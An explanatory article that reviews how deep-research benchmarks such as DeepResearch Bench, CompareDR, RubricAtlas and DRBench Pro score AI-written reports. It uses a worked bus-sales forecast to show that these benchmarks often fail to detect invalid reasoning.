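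In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a language model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by more than one person. The model combined a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a man from American football, as if they were the same person. The biography is false as a whole, but it has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact. When the researchers required facts that seemed to be about one person to match a single person's page, scores for two of the models they tested fell by 8% to 16%.

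Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, came closer to testing an argument. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, reordered the events and had a model rewrite each one as a smooth story. In their example, a man was violent before a breakup and before the woman went out with someone else. In the reordered version, her going out seems to provoke the violence, though each event is still true on its own.

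They then measured how often an evaluator scores an honest summary above a misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore reached 50.45%, and GPT-4o mini reached only 64.23% even when it read each text whole. Newer models may well beat that figure, but they can't fix a method that splits the text first, because splitting removes the order of events before the judge sees the text.

A checker can still test an inference that an author puts into a single sentence. Given "Sales rose because battery prices fell", for example, it can look for evidence of the causal link. Huang and colleagues included errors in sentences like this in their hidden set. In one, they changed a finding that persistence was "among the factors" behind language learners' listening scores to say that it was the primary factor. But a checker tests such a sentence against the literature, not whether the report has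 given its readers a reason to believe it. And when an inference runs over several sentences, the checker is never given the whole inference at once.

One alternative is to judge each claim in light of the claims before it. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, call a sequence of claims y₁, …, yₙ coherently factual if every yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. Their example is a geometry problem with an unknown p:

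1. The slope of a line is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. So p = 8.

An earlier method, which removed doubtful claims one at a time, deleted step 2 and kept step 3. The remaining claims were all true, but "these" no longer referred to anything, so the shortened solution fails under the new definition.

The bus report's forecast would fail too, since nobody can deduce 24,000 from the sentences before it. Nearly every honest forecast would also fail, because evidence about the future makes a conclusion likely without proving it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, where deduction is the right standard, and even there they did not formally define "deducible" because it depends on the reader. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the idea to scientific text, and HiEviDR-Bench, discussed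 below, uses graphs to trace a report's conclusions back to its evidence.

### Voting on a forecast

The bus report has a 100% match rate on ReportBench's check of cited statements, because each of its four sentences of evidence matches its source. The reference check would need an expert survey on electric buses for comparison, and its result would depend only on which sources the report cites.

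That leaves two uncited statements, "Sales will therefore reach 24,000 in 2028" and "The renewal cycle will hold growth to 15% a year." It isn't clear whether GPT-4o should extract them, because they are both specific claims about events, which it should include, and analysis, which it should leave out. If it leaves them out, the report has no uncited statements to score, and its conclusion isn't evaluated.

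If GPT-4o includes them, the instructions require each of the six votes on a statement to be "true" or "false". Each voter receives only the statement, without the country or product the forecast concerns. Adding that context would not help much, because the 2028 figures don't exist yet. A voter might answer "true" because it finds an industry forecast with a similar number, or "false" because it finds nothing. In the first case, the vote measures agreement with other forecasters, who may have no better argument. Both statements could also pass the vote, although they contradict each other.

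A "false" verdict would barely change a longer report's score. OpenAI's system wrote about 39 uncited statements per report, so one more false statement would lower its factual accuracy by about 2.6 points, whether it was the main conclusion or a passing remark. Huang and colleagues rank claims by importance, from irrelevant remarks to "backbone" claims that support the whole thesis, but they use the ranking to choose which claims to check, not to weight the score.

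Their labels also include "inconclusive", and they class statements about events that haven't happened yet as non-verifiable. This is more honest than voting on whether such statements are true or false, but it leaves forecasts without a score.

*CompareDR* (November 2026) goes further by allowing verdicts such as "partial" and "insufficient material" on a claim, and by letting several sources support a claim together. Its instructions also tell the judge not to "infer missing premises". Given the bus forecast and the passages behind the four facts, a judge that followed these rules should answer "insufficient material", because the passages contain no warrant for the step to 24,000 buses.

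The rewritten forecast from the first section, "If growth stays near the 20% of 2025, sales will probably reach about 20,700 in 2028", would do better because it includes its premise and the rest is arithmetic on the sales figures. But the judge may not use the report's own text as evidence. If the author had explained the growth assumption in one sentence and written only "Sales will probably reach about 20,700 in 2028" in the next, the same argument could also get "insufficient material".

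## DeepResearch Bench: scoring a whole report against a reference report

A checker that takes statements one at a time can't assess how they fit together, but a judge that reads the whole report might. In June 2025, Du, Xu and colleagues built *DeepResearch Bench* on this idea. Its judge reads each report alongside a reference report on the same question and scores both.

The benchmark has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. The researchers filtered 96,147 real queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search and found 44,019 that called for deep research. They set each field's share of the tasks to roughly match its share of those queries. Experts in each field then proposed the tasks. One task is to find out how the world's wealthiest governments invest.

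DeepResearch Bench scores a report's overall quality with RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation) and its citations with FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness).

### How RACE calculates a score

RACE has four dimensions, which are the same for every task:

| Dimension | What a good report does |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Covers the key areas and omits nothing important |
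| Insight, also called depth | "deeply analyzes causes, impacts, and trends, providing valuable insights" |
| Instruction following | Keeps to the topic and answers the question directly |
| Readability | Has "a clear structure, fluent language" and is easy to understand |

An LLM judge, originally Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapts these dimensions to each task:

1. It reads the task and proposes a weight for each dimension. It does this several times, and RACE averages the results.
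2. It writes a list of criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1.
3. It reads the report and the reference report together and gives both a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion.

The weights turn these marks into one total for each report. If T is the total of the report under test and R is the total of the reference, the final score is

RACE = T / (T + R)

Du and colleagues give the judge a sample task on whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars. The weights for this task are 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability. Suppose a report averages 8, 6, 9 and 8 on the four dimensions. Its total is 2.4 + 2.1 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 7.5. If the reference report gets 8 on every dimension, the score is 7.5 / (7.5 + 8) = 0.484, which leaderboards show as 48.4.

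A score of 50 means the two reports did equally well. The same formula can also score each dimension. In an example from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a report on the governments task gets 45.23 for comprehensiveness and 51.12 for insight, so it was less complete than its reference but slightly more insightful.

The formula compresses differences between high-scoring reports. A perfect report compared with a reference that earned 8 out of 10 scores only 55.6 (100 × 10 / 18). A score of 55 means that the judge gave the report about 22% more points than the reference (55 / 45 = 1.22).

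Du and colleagues added the reference because a judge that read reports in isolation tended to give them all high marks. But the references come from the April 2025 version of Gemini's deep research system, not from experts.

### How FACT counts citations

FACT works much like ReportBench's check of cited statements, but it counts a fact only once when several statements cite the same page for it.

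DeepResearch Bench then computes two scores. Citation accuracy is the share of supported statements in each report, averaged over all tasks. Effective citations is the average number of supported statements per report. If a system has 8 supported statements out of 10 on one task and 30 out of 60 on another, its citation accuracy is (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%, and it averages (8 + 30) / 2 = 19 effective citations per report.

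DeepResearch Bench used Gemini 2.5 Flash to determine whether a page supported a statement. In a check on 100 statements, its labels matched human judgments for 96% of the statements people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

The two numbers can rank systems in opposite orders. In spring 2025, Gemini's system had 111 effective citations per report with an accuracy of 81%, while Perplexity's had 31 with an accuracy of 90%. A longer report has room for more citations, so the count partly measures length.

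Neither method lets a judge trace an argument back to its sources. FACT pairs statements with cited pages but doesn't assess how the statements relate to each other. RACE scores the whole text, but only after a language model has removed every citation, because long citations can interfere with the judge's scoring. That model is also told to keep the text "coherent and smooth", so it could conceivably fix a rough transition before the judge reads it.

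### Agreement with human experts

To test RACE, Du and colleagues collected reports by four systems on the 50 Chinese tasks. For each task, three people with a master's degree and relevant knowledge scored all four reports on the four dimensions and overall. More than 70 people took part and spent 225 hours in total.

The main measure is how often the report that RACE scored higher in a pair also had the higher average score from the experts. The table shows the result for RACE and several simpler versions of it.

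| Method | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|
| One overall mark from 0 to 10, without criteria | 58.89% |
| RACE without a reference report | 66.56% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.33% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.11% |
| Full RACE | 71.33% |
| Human experts with each other | 68.44% |

The reference and the criteria both help, but the weights add almost nothing, as in HelloBench. RACE agrees with the average of three experts' opinions slightly more often than the experts agree with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the average is steadier than any one expert's opinion.

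Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between RACE and the experts, but they calculated it from the average scores of only four systems, and even the single overall mark reached 0.989. Within individual tasks, the correlation averaged 0.60, and that was after they dropped 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts disagreed too much.

The study can't show whether RACE detects bad arguments, because nobody asked the experts to look for them. The experts received only basic scoring criteria and spent about an hour and a half on four reports, or some 22 minutes each. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review of one report takes 30 to 60 minutes. If the hurried experts preferred reports that looked more analytical, a judge with the same preference would agree with them.

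### Where logic enters the score

The judge's instructions describe insight as "the depth, originality, logic, and value of the analysis and conclusions", so logic is one of four qualities within one of four dimensions. For readability, the judge considers structure, language, the presentation of data and ease of understanding, but a report can have all of these without a sound argument.

Whether RACE tests an inference depends on the criteria the judge writes for the task. The judge might include "Does the forecast follow from the data?", but it doesn't have to. It could instead ask for a discussion of causes, an original perspective and useful recommendations, and a report can meet all three criteria with paragraphs that only sound analytical. A rubric that experts write in advance can require the judge to check the reasoning.

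Even when a criterion covers logic, the judge only has to write a short comparison and give two marks, so it can give a high mark without tracing the argument, as in HelloBench. Experiments such as REFLECT test whether automated judges notice a broken argument anyway.

A single criterion also has little effect on the score. Suppose insight has a weight of 0.35 and four equally weighted criteria, one of them on logic. A report that gets 8 on every criterion, as does its reference, scores 50. If its conclusion doesn't follow from anything and its logic mark drops to 2, its total falls by 6 × 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.525. Its score then falls by 1.7 points, to 100 × 7.475 / (7.475 + 8) = 48.3.

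### RACE and the bus report

Suppose a system expanded the bus report to full length without improving its argument, and the judge used the weights from the charging-station example. The report covers the expected topics, so it could get 8 for comprehensiveness. It answers the question with a definite number and reads well, so it could get 9 for both instruction following and readability, leaving only insight to be scored.

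A judge might give it 8 for discussing policy, prices and buyers' habits, or 3 if the judge checks the arithmetic and notices the contradiction. The table assumes that the reference gets 8 on everything, except in the last row.

| What happens | Bus report's total | Reference's total | RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge doesn't test the forecast | 8.35 | 8.00 | 51.1 |
| The judge tests it, and only the bus report fails | 6.60 | 8.00 | 45.2 |
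| The judge tests it, and the reference fails too | 6.60 | 6.25 | 51.4 |

So a broken argument can lower the score by about six points, but only if the judge tests the argument and the reference report doesn't have the same fault. Even in the last row, where the judge does everything right, the bus report scores above 50.

FACT wouldn't help. Citation accuracy would be 100%, as in ReportBench, and the forecast has no citation, so FACT never considers it.

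### Coherence as structure and flow

Some benchmarks score coherence, which sounds closer to logic than insight does. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced DeepResearch-ReportEval, which has 100 tasks and no reference reports. GPT-4o scores each report from 0 to 4 on comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insightfulness and overall quality. Separate checks detect repetition and citations that don't support their claims.

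Fan and colleagues define coherence as "organizational structure and logical flow". A report gets 4 if it is well organized, has smooth transitions and is easy to understand, and 1 if it is chaotic, with "large logical leaps, making it difficult for readers to follow". A leap therefore matters mainly because it confuses the reader. The bus report jumps from four facts to a forecast, but few readers would find it hard to follow, so it could easily get a 3.

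The results fit this reading. Perplexity's system scored highest on coherence, at 3.60, and lowest on insightfulness, at 2.96. Its reports averaged 1,245 tokens (short pieces of text), while Gemini's averaged more than 9,000 and scored lowest on coherence, at 3.15. Fan and colleagues link Perplexity's high coherence score to its concise style and bullet points. Bullet points are easy to follow, but they can leave out the reasons that connect one point to the next.

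The definition of insightfulness mentions "well-reasoned arguments", but the scoring instructions for GPT-4o leave this out. Under those instructions, GPT-4o judges whether the report integrates its material and shows independent thinking.

To check for repetition, GPT-4o reads up to 30 pairs of paragraphs from a report and scores how much each pair overlaps. It doesn't check whether the paragraphs are consistent. If one paragraph forecast 24,000 buses and another contradicted it by limiting growth to 15%, the pair should still get full marks, because neither paragraph repeats the other. The same procedure could check for contradictions if GPT-4o were instructed to look for them.

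GPT-4o agreed moderately with human experts. Its quality marks differed from the experts' average by 0.72 points on the five-point scale, on the same 120 reports that Fan and colleagues had used to refine the instructions. When experts ranked three reports on each question, their rankings matched GPT-4o's in 61% of cases.

### Scores in 2026 and the change of judge

Google planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, RACE's judge, in June 2026, so *DeepResearch Bench* switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on May 11 and kept the same reference reports. In earlier tests on the 200 reports that experts had scored, all three candidate judges agreed with the experts 1.3 to 3 points more often than the experts agreed with each other.

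The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, published by the Chinese company Meituan in September 2026, gives scores for Meituan's own system and three competitors, along with the official leaderboard of September 14. The old judge's scores for the 2025 systems come from Du and colleagues.

| System | Overall, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Overall, judged by GPT-5.5 | Insight, judged by GPT-5.5 | Readability, judged by GPT-5.5 |
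|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 systems* | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 49.98 | 49.92 | 49.58 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 47.84 | 46.69 | 47.62 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 43.05 | 41.27 | 46.03 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 41.22 | 38.12 | 45.72 |
| *2026 systems* | | | | |
| ATH-Voicepica (top of the leaderboard) | – | 55.99 | 56.77 | 53.27 |
| LongCat | – | 55.25 | 56.48 | 49.96 |
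| ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 54.95 | 55.82 | 51.51 |
| Claude with Opus 5 | – | 53.43 | 53.87 | 51.35 |
| Gemini with 3.7 Flash | – | 50.21 | 50.73 | 49.28 |

The four 2025 systems kept their order under the new judge, but each scored 0.8 to 1.1 points higher. LongCat leads ChatGPT's system by only 0.30 points, so comparing scores from different judges could easily put the wrong system ahead. Even under one judge the lead may be noise, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* does not claim it is statistically significant.

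Gemini's score of nearly 50 in 2025 is unsurprising because its reports were compared with references from the same system. The 2026 scores show progress, since the judge now rates the leading systems' reports higher on average than those one of the best systems wrote in April 2025, especially for insight.

But a score above 50 doesn't mean that a report is as good as an expert's, or that its conclusions follow from its evidence. An insight score of 56 could reflect better reasoning, more causes and trends, or more confident analysis, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

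### CompareDR: which report contributes more

A reference report provides a baseline for comparison, but it doesn't show which differences between two reports matter. *CompareDR*, from November 2026, examines those differences. Its example is two reports on Japan's elderly consumers. One estimates the market's size and tests how the estimate depends on its assumptions, while the other describes groups of consumers and what they might buy. Both could meet the task's requirements yet be useful for different decisions.

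The benchmark takes 40 tasks from three existing benchmarks, including six from DeepResearch Bench, and has 360 reports by nine systems. Of its 1,099 criteria, 776 are pointwise and 323 are pairwise. People reviewed and fixed all the criteria before scoring began, whereas in RACE the judge writes its own.

One of its five dimensions, Reasoning, covers "Analytical depth, stated assumptions, and validity of inferences". All 98 Reasoning criteria compare two reports. To apply them, a language model first turns each report into a graph whose links show which claims the author uses to support others. The model is told to record every inference the author makes with a word like "therefore", and not to invent missing reasoning. Another step finds the passages where the two reports differ. The judge then compares the reports in both orders and is told to treat the links as unverified.

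| System | Reasoning | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-6 | 74.83 | 72.35 | 83.08 |
| LongCat | 82.64 | 66.61 | 82.62 |
| Kimi with K3 | 70.19 | 74.52 | 78.86 |
| Claude with Opus 5 | 52.03 | 45.33 | 66.93 |
| Gemini with 3.7 Flash | 35.51 | 33.42 | 51.22 |
| Qwen with 3.8 Max | 16.05 | 12.44 | 38.45 |

The table shows six of the nine systems, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The Reasoning score separates them far more clearly than the insight score in RACE does, but it counts for only 10% of the total. A report's Reasoning score also depends on the other reports on the same task, so LongCat's 82.64 doesn't mean that 83% of its inferences are valid. Several members of the LongCat team also created *CompareDR*, so an independent test of LongCat's lead in Reasoning would be useful.

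Here too, the ranking of systems depends on which model is the judge. On 20 tasks and four systems, a DeepSeek model produced the same ranking as GPT-5.5, but the correlation between GPT-5.5's ranking and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 0.4.

On 80 pairs of reports, the method chose the same winner as a human reviewer in 69 cases, or 86%, with a kappa of 0.746. For Reasoning alone, agreement was 79%. A simpler method, in which GPT-5.5 read both reports and chose directly, reached 84% overall, a difference too small to be reliable on 80 pairs. Only one person, a member of the project team, judged the pairs, so the study doesn't show how often two people would agree.

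In a second test of RACE, *CompareDR* had an AI model rewrite each of 40 reports into a better, a worse and an equally good version. The edits changed the analysis, qualifiers, synthesis and presentation but kept the facts and topics. People then confirmed the direction of each change. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, RACE scored only 20 of the 40 worse versions more than 0.30 points below the originals, the threshold that suited it best. It detected 12 of the 40 improvements. *CompareDR*'s own method detected 19 of the worse versions and 32 of the improvements, though with a different judge.

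So RACE missed half of the reports that had become worse in ways other than their facts or coverage. The published figures for RACE don't separate edits to the reasoning from edits to the style, so they don't show how it treats broken inferences. *CompareDR* does separate them for its own method, which correctly classified 32 of 56 changes in reasoning (57%). Guessing among three answers would give about 33%.

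*CompareDR* is more likely than RACE to expose the fault if it compares the bus report with the rewritten version, which forecasts about 20,700 sales. The word "therefore" should produce a link from the four facts to the forecast of 24,000, and the graph has a type of link for claims that weaken another claim, which suits the 15% limit. A judge assessing the validity of the inferences in both versions would be comparing an argument that skips a step with a calculation that includes it. But as in any pairwise comparison, if the other report were equally flawed, one of the two could still win, perhaps for its better discussion of batteries.

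## RubricAtlas: separating complete analysis from valid argument

RACE combines logic and depth of analysis in one score for insight. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) separates the two. Its completeness score measures whether a report contains the analyses experts usually carry out. Separate rules cover validity, or whether the evidence and inferences in those analyses are sound. Two LLM judges mostly agreed on completeness but rarely on validity, and the researchers left the validity rules out of the score.

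### Requirements from 3,079 expert reports

A single expert report shows what one author chose to cover, so Wang and colleagues sought a broader standard by collecting 3,079 Chinese financial reports that 64 institutions issued between January and September 2026. They sorted the reports into 99 research types, each a family of questions about one industry, such as how oil and gas producers operate and create value. The median type has 30 reports.

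Language models then built a tree of requirements for each type:

1. They extracted the questions that each report answers.
2. They merged questions that recur across reports, and a second model checked the result. Most questions with fewer than three supporting reports dropped out.
3. From the passages that answer each question, they derived *required results*, worded without company names or dates.
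4. They divided each required result into *checkpoints* that a judge can answer with yes or no.

This produced 921 questions, 2,784 required results and 8,160 checkpoints. The requirements specify what to analyze but not what to conclude. They also reflect professional habit, so they will probably omit any reasoning step that most analysts skip.

One question for oil and gas producers is which verifiable capabilities give a firm an advantage over its peers, and whether that advantage can last. It appears in 14 of the 21 reports of this type and has three required results. The report must name a capability and give a metric for it, compare the firm with named peers on the same metric, and state what would sustain or erode the advantage.

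The score for a required result is the share of its checkpoints that the report passes. Most required results also have a negative criterion, which describes a tempting substitute for the real analysis. If the judge finds the substitute, the required result scores 0. Here the substitute is a comparison with industry averages instead of named peers.

Suppose each of the three required results has three checkpoints, and a report passes all three for the first result, two for the second and one for the third. The question's score is the mean, (1 + 0.67 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.67. If the second result is a peer comparison and the report used an industry average instead, that result would score 0 and the mean would fall to 0.44. In practice, the two judges found such substitutes in only 262 and 151 of 25,164 cases.

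The report's total score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted mean of its question scores. Questions that most expert reports of the type address have a weight of 10. The rest, which the researchers consider a better test of analytical depth, have a weight of 20.

The judge cites a passage for every "yes" and gives a reason for every "no", so a reader can trace each decision. But the judge doesn't assess whether the facts or inferences are correct. Wang and colleagues note that a comparison can include all the required metrics and still use inappropriate peers.

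### Checkpoints for the bus report

RubricAtlas has no tree for the bus report, so the checkpoints below are invented in its style. The question is how fast sales will grow and what could slow them.

| Required result | Checkpoint | Bus report |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers of demand | Names a factor that could raise sales | Yes, charging funds |
| | Gives a figure for at least one factor | Yes, battery prices fell 10% |
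| Forecast | Gives a sales figure for the target year | Yes, 24,000 |
| | Gives past sales for comparison | Yes, 10,000 and 12,000 |
| Limits on growth | Names a factor that could slow sales | Yes, the renewal cycle |
| | Gives a figure for its effect | Yes, 15% a year |
| | States a condition under which the forecast would fail | No |

The three required results score 1, 1 and 0.67, for a total of 89 out of 100. The sentence that contradicts the forecast accounts for two of the six passes. Deleting it would make the report consistent but lower the score to 67.

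The rewritten forecast of about 20,700 buses would score 100 because it states its conditions. But the forecast of 24,000 would also score 100 if it stated a condition. The checkpoints reward a report for including a forecast and its limits, whether or not the forecast follows from the evidence.

### How stable the completeness score is

Ten AI agents wrote reports on 99 tasks, one for each research type, and 989 of the 990 runs succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average completeness, 59.5, and MiniMax M3 the lowest, 49.4.

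There is a strong case for combining many expert reports, because a single report covers a median of 54% of the questions for its report type. Three reports together cover 79% on average, and ten cover 96%.

Wang and colleagues also rescored the agents using only the questions in the one expert report behind each task. Scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and the ranking changed. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

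tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten agents form 45 pairs. Tau was 0.60, which means that 36 pairs kept their order and 9 reversed.

Part of this change comes from having fewer questions. Random sets of the same size raised scores by 1.2 points and gave a tau of 0.81. When the random sets also matched the mix of common and rarer questions, the gain was 5.6 points and the average tau was 0.74. So the choice of report still matters after both adjustments. But RubricAtlas reused its existing questions and verdicts, so this is only indirect evidence about rubrics written from a single report.

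The two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, gave the same answer on 85.4% of 81,469 checkpoint decisions (kappa = 0.71). GPT-6-luna's scores were 8 points lower on average, but the judges ranked the agents similarly (tau = 0.87).

Agreement with a person was lower. The paper's first author, a graduate student in finance, answered 300 checkpoints without seeing the judges' answers. Kappa was 0.49 with DeepSeek and 0.43 with GPT. The sample was deliberately difficult. The judges disagreed on a third of it, compared with about 15% of all decisions. Reweighting the sample to match the full set gives raw agreement of about 81% with DeepSeek and 78% with GPT. But where both judges had answered no, the author answered yes in 22 of 100 cases. A single auditor who helped design the method can't show which answers are right, but the audit suggests that the judges share some errors.

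When the researchers removed every passage that answered a particular question, that question's average score fell, as expected, from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT. Scores for unrelated questions barely changed. Adding 40% irrelevant text or duplicating paragraphs produced no detectable gain, although a test on 30 reports could miss a gain of up to about 3 points. The researchers didn't test padding that stays on topic but adds nothing.

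### Ten rules for finding flawed arguments

To assess validity, Wang and colleagues wrote ten rules that apply to any report. Each judge read the passages relevant to a question and flagged any violations, without seeing the completeness requirements. The table shows how many of 9,196 answered questions each judge flagged.

| What the rule covers | DeepSeek | GPT | Both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
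| Whether a reader can check key calculations | 3,030 | 1,194 | 898 | 0.29 |
| Overstated claims about causes and contributions | 1,516 | 1,362 | 567 | 0.28 |
| Consistency of objects, metrics and baselines | 2,481 | 1,896 | 875 | 0.22 |
| Support for a conclusion's scope and certainty | 1,138 | 711 | 271 | 0.22 |
| Whether, when and under what conditions things happen | 640 | 339 | 101 | 0.17 |
| Whether information is valid at the research cutoff | 180 | 44 | 18 | 0.15 |
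| Accuracy of facts and citations | 1,073 | 317 | 114 | 0.12 |
| Necessary inferential steps | 851 | 638 | 125 | 0.10 |
| Treatment of important conflicts and uncertainties | 706 | 193 | 41 | 0.06 |
| Source qualifications for the claims made | 341 | 25 | 8 | 0.04 |

The median kappa is 0.16, compared with 0.71 for the completeness checkpoints on the same reports.

Four of these rules fit the faults in the bus report: those on calculations, on scope and certainty, on inferential steps, and on conflicts. The rule on inferential steps is the closest to a missing warrant, and the rule on conflicts is the closest to a contradiction, but their kappas are only 0.10 and 0.06.

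The judges flagged similar numbers of questions for missing inferential steps, but they flagged only 125 of the same questions. If they had flagged questions at random, they would have shared about 59. Their raw agreement on this rule was 87%, slightly higher than for the checkpoints, mainly because both usually found nothing wrong.

Averaging over many questions improved the judges' agreement a little. The two judges' rankings of the agents by how often their answers had any flaw had a tau of 0.53. This is lower than the 0.87 for completeness, but both figures are uncertain enough that the difference may not be real. The flaw rates also depended heavily on the judge. DeepSeek found at least one flaw in 62% to 75% of answers, depending on the agent, and GPT in 39% to 63%.

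Wang and colleagues kept the rules out of the score because the result would have depended on which judge they used and because they had no validated way to weigh flaws against completeness. They publish the flags only as diagnostics.

### Is validity hard to judge, or were the rules poor?

The trial can't settle this, because the rules differed from the checkpoints in several ways at once. A checkpoint specifies what counts as a pass, while a rule against "overstated" claims leaves the threshold to the judge. The rules also required the judge to search for ten kinds of fault instead of checking one specified item. DeepSeek ran with less reasoning effort on the rules than on the checkpoints, while GPT ran with high effort on both. Wang and colleagues suggest these explanations but didn't test them separately. Nobody checked which flagged flaws were real, so one judge could be much better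 than the other.

On calculations, DeepSeek flagged 75% of the questions that GPT flagged, plus 2,132 others. The judges seem to have looked for a similar fault but applied different thresholds. With flag rates this far apart, kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.47 even if DeepSeek had flagged every question that GPT did. A clearer definition of a checkable calculation might remove much of the disagreement.

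Overstated claims are a harder case. One judge flagged 1,516 questions and the other flagged 1,362, but both flagged only 567 of the same questions. They disagreed about which claims were overstated, so a stricter or looser threshold alone wouldn't help.

Rare faults also lower kappa. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, yet their kappa was 0.14. But rarity doesn't fully explain the low kappa here. Of the 1,364 questions that at least one judge flagged for missing inferential steps, both judges flagged only 9%.

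People can agree on validity when the question is narrow. In *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2017) asked three trained annotators whether an argument's premises gave enough evidence for its claim. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on 433 essay paragraphs. In one argument that failed, the writer used the Great Barrier Reef as the only example to conclude that tourism harms natural habitats in general.

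Their annotators had a written guideline and joint training sessions, and the arguments they judged averaged only 4.5 sentences. Many of the remaining disagreements involved qualifiers. One example is enough to show that something *can* happen, but annotators tended to overlook the "can" and mark the argument as insufficient. One annotator also seemed to accept longer arguments more readily, which is a concern for research reports.

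Language models may also do better with questions that fit the argument. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had nine models defend their answers to 200 moral dilemmas. A judge identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences, and asked the standard critical questions for that type. Two judges then scored the replies on whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. In 89.6% of cases, they agreed on whether the defense failed.

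That figure isn't corrected for chance, and most models rarely failed. Two models accounted for 68% of the failures. For each of them, the judges disagreed in about 30% of cases, and roughly half the defenses failed. If both judges failed about half the defenses, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be only about 0.4. That is still better than any of the ten rules achieved, but the tasks differ a lot. These models could answer questions about their reasoning, whereas a judge can't get a missing warrant from a finished report.

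Even specific checks don't produce perfect agreement. In *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from an overlapping team, three experienced financial analysts applied yes-or-no checks that language models had written for each question. Their average kappa was 0.62. Three LLM judges then applied each of 14,450 such checks to ten reports, and were unanimous on all ten for 25.5% of the checks. When one judge repeated its work, its answers changed most often for checks on insight (10%) and least often for checks on following instructions (7%).

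Luan and colleagues keep only the checks on which every judge gives the same verdict. This makes the scores more reproducible, but if judges disagree most about reasoning, it will also tend to remove the checks that test reasoning.

On balance, the RubricAtlas trial is evidence against general rules with loose thresholds, not against judging validity. Wang and colleagues propose checks for particular questions, such as whether growth follows from the stated inputs. For the bus report, a judge could use a short calculation to check whether the stated growth rates produce 24,000 sales in 2028. It is harder to write such a check for every important inference and to show that judges apply it correctly. Experts could write these checks by hand, or a language model could generate them for each question, as in *ReportLogic*.

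Wang and colleagues suggest that, if validity scores become reliable, one agent should rank above another only if it is at least as good on both completeness and validity, and better on at least one. Extra coverage could then never make up for a worse argument, whereas it can in a weighted sum of the two scores.

### DRBench Pro: coverage as the main target

RubricAtlas tried to measure validity, while *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 13, 2026) mainly targets knowledge coverage. Huang, Yan and colleagues started from 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links up to three steps away, building a tree of related topics around each article. Claude Opus 4.8 then selected parts of each tree, wrote a research question about them and turned every link into a rubric. The benchmark has 144 tasks and 44,102 rubrics, or about 306 per task.

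For a task on the history of roguelike video games, one rubric requires that the report "explicitly states or clearly paraphrases" that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name. The next rubric covers the permanent death of characters in the game, and another covers players who got around it by copying saved files. The agent receives only the research question, not these rubrics.

*DRBench Pro* calculates two scores from the judge's verdicts. Breadth measures how evenly a report covers the main branches of the tree, and depth measures how far it follows chains of related topics. The overall score for a task is the square root of breadth times depth. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, averaged 57.04%.

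Depth may sound like a measure of reasoning, because a gap in a chain lowers the score. For each link that has others below it, the formula is

D = 0.25x + 0.75d(0.75 + 0.25x)

where x is 1 if the report covers the link and 0 if it doesn't, and d is the combined depth of the links below. At the end of a chain, D is simply x. In a single chain of three links, a report that covers all three gets 1. If it omits the middle one, that link's depth is 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.56, and the whole chain gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.67.

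But the missing link is a topic rather than a reason. The paper's discussion of "logical coherence" gives the example of a report that describes *Rogue*'s importance in one section and a game it inspired in another. That order suits a history, but neither statement has to support a conclusion.

The judge's verdicts on individual rubrics matched human labels well, with a macro-F1 score of 0.893 out of 1, so the benchmark appears to measure coverage reliably. If the bus report were graded with one such rubric for each of its four sentences of evidence, it would get full marks, even if its forecast were changed from 24,000 to 240,000.

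## HiEviDR-Bench: tracing a conclusion back to its evidence

While the chains in DRBench Pro link topics, *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) gives each question a graph of which evidence supports which claims, and which claims support the answer. A report gets credit for its answer only if it also contains the steps in that graph. This is much closer to a test of logical quality than a list of topics is, but the judge looks for the reference steps and doesn't check whether the report's own conclusion follows from them.

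### The evidence graph

A graph in this sense is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows between them. HiEviDR-Bench has three kinds of node:

- An *evidence node* holds one passage, table or image from a source.
- A *claim node* holds an intermediate statement that rests on evidence or on simpler claims.
- The single *conclusion node* holds the answer.

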